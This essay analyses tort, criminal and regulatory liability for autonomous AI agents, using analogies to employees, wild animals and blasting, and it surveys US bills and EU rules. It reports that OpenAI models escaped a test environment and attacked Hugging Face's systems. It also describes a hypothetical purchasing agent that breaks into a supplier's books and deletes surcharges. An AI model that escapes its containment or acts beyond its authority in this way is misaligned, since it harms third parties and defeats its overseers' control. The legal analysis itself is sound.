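Age limits and crisis lines protect people who talk to chatbots, but they would not have helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems, with limited immediate consequences. By the end of September, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators of both parties wanted the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for such attacks.

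### No reader, no customer, no criminal

Most of the comparisons that lawyers use for chatbots don't fit the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not depend on persuading anyone, so the law on books and games is irrelevant, and so is most of the free-speech defence. There was no patient to treat or prescribe for. Gun makers have immunity when a person commits a crime with their product, but no person set out to commit this one. The difficulty is that OpenAI's models took steps nobody had specified. This is a problem of agency rather than interactivity, since an AI agent can do damage without talking to anybody.

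Senator Josh Hawley still prefers to compare agents to products. "They're a product," he said at a hearing on 30 September, arguing that people who make one recklessly should answer for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The comparison works for an agent that a company has sold, but strict product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and a developer running a test isn't selling anything. If a carmaker's prototype rolled off the test track into someone's house, the resident would sue for careless testing, and product liability law would be of little use.

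Hugging Face could likewise argue that OpenAI tested its models carelessly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that state tort law is flexible enough to support claims over agents, Roll Call reports. Hugging Face's claim would still be difficult, because few companies have run such tests and a jury would have no settled standard of care to apply. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and they disagree about whether corrupted data count as damaged property. Claimants therefore have reason to prefer stricter rules.

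### An employee

An employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits within the job, however carefully the employer hired and supervised. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the wall of the dry dock that held it. This let in water, the ship slid off its blocks, and part of the dock sank. Although the government hadn't wanted this, Judge Henry Friendly made it pay, reasoning that an enterprise should bear the cost of accidents "characteristic of its activities".

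His reasoning applies well to AI agents. OpenAI didn't want its models to attack Hugging Face, but a company that builds agents and tests their ability to hack can expect some of them to go too far.

The usual limit on an employer's liability fits AI agents less well. An employer is not liable when a worker is off on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own", such as driving the firm's cart to visit a friend. An AI agent has no personal errands or time off, so almost anything it does could count as part of the job.

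An employer's liability also depends on the employee having done something wrong. A court finds that a lorry driver was careless and then makes the haulage company pay. An AI agent owes no legal duties, so a court would have to ask whether the same conduct by a person would have been wrongful.

A Canadian tribunal avoided that step in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. That reasoning works when a company publishes something, but not when its agent enters somebody else's system.

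Ohm applied the employee comparison to criminal law. He told the senators that reports on OpenAI's incident "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the intent that prosecutors lack. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), federal courts have been able to convict a company by attributing an employee's intentions to it. If an agent were legally an employee, a court might attribute the agent's apparent purpose to OpenAI in the same way. But existing law attributes only human intentions, and nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack.

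Lawyers disagree about how much that matters. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju of Rimon Law thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. Bailey has the better reading of the statute, because knowing that some agent may attack someone is not the same as intending a particular break-in. Kajunju's argument would be more useful in a civil case, where it resembles the old "one-bite" rule for dog owners.

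### A tiger or a dog

Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite only if he already had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Many American states have since made owners strictly liable for the first bite too. Someone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm that such animals tend to do, even if this one had always seemed tame, because he has brought an unusual danger into the neighbourhood and care can't reliably remove it.

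In the English case *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog ran barking at a trained elephant called Bullu. Bullu chased the dog and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. The judge thought Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus strictly liable because the law classes elephants as wild.

The comparison with animals avoids the problem of intent, because courts don't have to decide what an animal intended. But it understates the developer's role. A circus trains an elephant it didn't create, while a developer builds its model, chooses the training and can copy the result a thousand times. That is a reason to hold a developer to at least as strict a rule as a circus.

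The animal analogy leaves open whether an AI agent is more like a wild animal, such as a tiger, or a domestic one, such as a dog. If courts treated all agents as wild, a company would be strictly liable even for harm caused by a program that books meeting rooms. If they treated all agents as domestic, every developer could argue that it had no warning before its agent's first serious accident. A court could instead classify agents by what they can do, and treat a model as wild if the developer's own tests show that it can break into other people's systems. That might discourage testing, unless the court was just as strict with developers that had not tested.

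### Explosives

A company that blasts rock is strictly liable for the damage because blasting is abnormally dangerous. Under the modern Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The company exposes its neighbours to a risk from which only it gains. Strict liability gives it a reason to consider whether to blast there at all, a question courts rarely examine in negligence cases.

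Courts apply the category sparingly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable. He reasoned that negligence law was enough because careful maintenance of the car could have prevented the leak.

OpenAI could make a similar argument about containing its models. But to avoid strict liability, it would have to say that reasonable care prevents such attacks, and Hugging Face's lawyers would then ask why it had not taken that care. Claimants who want strict liability would argue instead that nobody yet knows how to make agents reliably safe. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organization Apollo Research, gave them some support at the Senate hearing when he said that models' capabilities are outpacing research on making them behave as intended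 (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's highest court denied the farmer compensation under strict liability because blasting is abnormally dangerous due to flying debris and shock waves, not fright to animals. Similarly, if AI agents are abnormally dangerous because they can attack hospitals and power grids, a court may decide that strict liability doesn't cover an agent's invoicing error.

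### Charging for the disaster in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. In October 2026, he said that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

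Weil argues that negligence law is too narrow. Courts consider whether the developer skipped an identifiable precaution, but seldom whether it should have released the model at all or spent another year on safety research. Strict liability would make the developer weigh those choices too.

But even strict liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost to society is $100 million. A company that can pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt faces an expected cost of only $1 million, and no insurer could cover the rest.

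Weil calls this uninsurable risk, and he would charge for it through punitive damages in smaller cases. If the same weakness has a one in ten chance of first causing a minor accident, a court hearing that case would add $990 million to the compensation. The company would then expect to pay the missing $99 million before any disaster happened. Weil would give the most weight to accidents that the precautions against a disaster would also have prevented, and he would require developers to carry insurance. The July incident, which did limited damage, is the kind of case he has in mind.

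The proposal conflicts with American law because Weil would award punitive damages without the malicious or reckless conduct they normally punish. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident in the example did $5 million of damage, the award would be 198 times the compensation. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, and this applies even more strongly to the victims of a disaster that has not happened. Legislation could give companies fair notice of the formula, but it could not remove the constitutional limits.

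A practical objection is that nobody knows the probability of the disaster. An expert who put it at one in 1,000 would justify an award 10,000 times larger than an expert who put it at one in 10 million. Weil can fairly answer that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess. That is a good reason for a legislature to tax the risk or require insurance, but a weaker reason to let jurors choose a number after an accident.

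In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed protecting privately certified developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, similar to the original version of California's Senate Bill 813. His proposal doesn't address cases like the July attack, in which no customer misused a model.

### Told to cut costs

In the July incident, OpenAI would have been the employer, the keeper and the blaster, so all three comparisons lead to the same defendant. Commercial agents usually involve more than one company.

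In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a model on its own servers. A software company (the deployer) uses the model to build a purchasing agent and sells access to a furniture maker (the user), which tells the agent to cut costs. The agent gets into a timber supplier's records and deletes surcharges, corrupting a year of invoices, and the supplier spends $300,000 repairing them. The developer, deployer and user had all taken reasonable care.

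| Comparison | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Probably not liable, like a college that trained the worker | Possibly liable, like an agency that lends out a worker but keeps control | Probably liable, because the agent was doing the user's work |
| Wild animal | Probably liable, because it houses the agent and can shut it down | Possibly liable, if it shares that control | Probably not liable, like someone who pays for a ride on an elephant |
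| Explosives | Liable if releasing the model is the dangerous activity | Liable if giving agents access to outside systems is | Probably not liable if many businesses use such agents |

The employee comparison depends on whose employee the agent is. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), an oil company lent a winch operator to a firm loading its ship, and the operator carelessly injured one of the firm's workers. The Supreme Court held the oil company liable because it still controlled the operator. The furniture maker could argue that it only gave the agent a task, while the deployer controlled how the agent worked.

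An instruction to cut costs is also ambiguous, though a human buyer would know that it doesn't permit tampering with a supplier's books. The law firm DWT (2026) expects disputes when agents follow ambiguous instructions or exceed their authority because of an error, and gives the example of an agent that books a much more expensive hotel than the user expected. A court that applied the employee rule would probably still hold the furniture maker liable because the deletions served its interests, even though the furniture maker is the company least able to change how the agent behaves.

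The animal comparison ties liability more closely to control. If the deployer had downloaded an open model and run it on its own computers, the deployer would be the keeper and the developer would be more like a breeder who had sold the animal.

Under the explosives rule, the supplier would have to show that corrupted invoices count as physical harm and that this harm came from the risk that makes agents abnormally dangerous. It might well fail on both. The EU's new product liability rules would not help it either, since they compensate only individuals and do not cover data used professionally.

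### Congress and Brussels

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build". That policy works only if plaintiffs can win such lawsuits, and Weil doubts that they can.

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Accounts differ on the standard it would set for developers. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as seeking strict liability, while Roll Call reports that the bill would cover reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users.

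The most detailed account, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a standard closer to negligence. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Under that version, the timber supplier would receive no compensation, because everyone in the example took reasonable care.

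Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help the supplier more. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care, so its rule is closer to the one for tigers and dynamite. Some senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

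Ohm asked for strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone. LaCasse reports that he also wants consumers to be able to sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack. Hacking victims can already sue under the Act for some losses, but it expressly bars claims over negligently designed software. Congress would probably have to change that provision before a private lawsuit under the Act over a badly designed agent could succeed.

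In Europe, a regulator may be the first to respond. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both disclosed that their agents hacked outside systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies could argue that the Act exempts research and testing before release, and so doesn't cover such incidents. Product liability has a similar gap, because it mostly begins when a company puts something on the market. Even if the Commission imposes a fine, Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.
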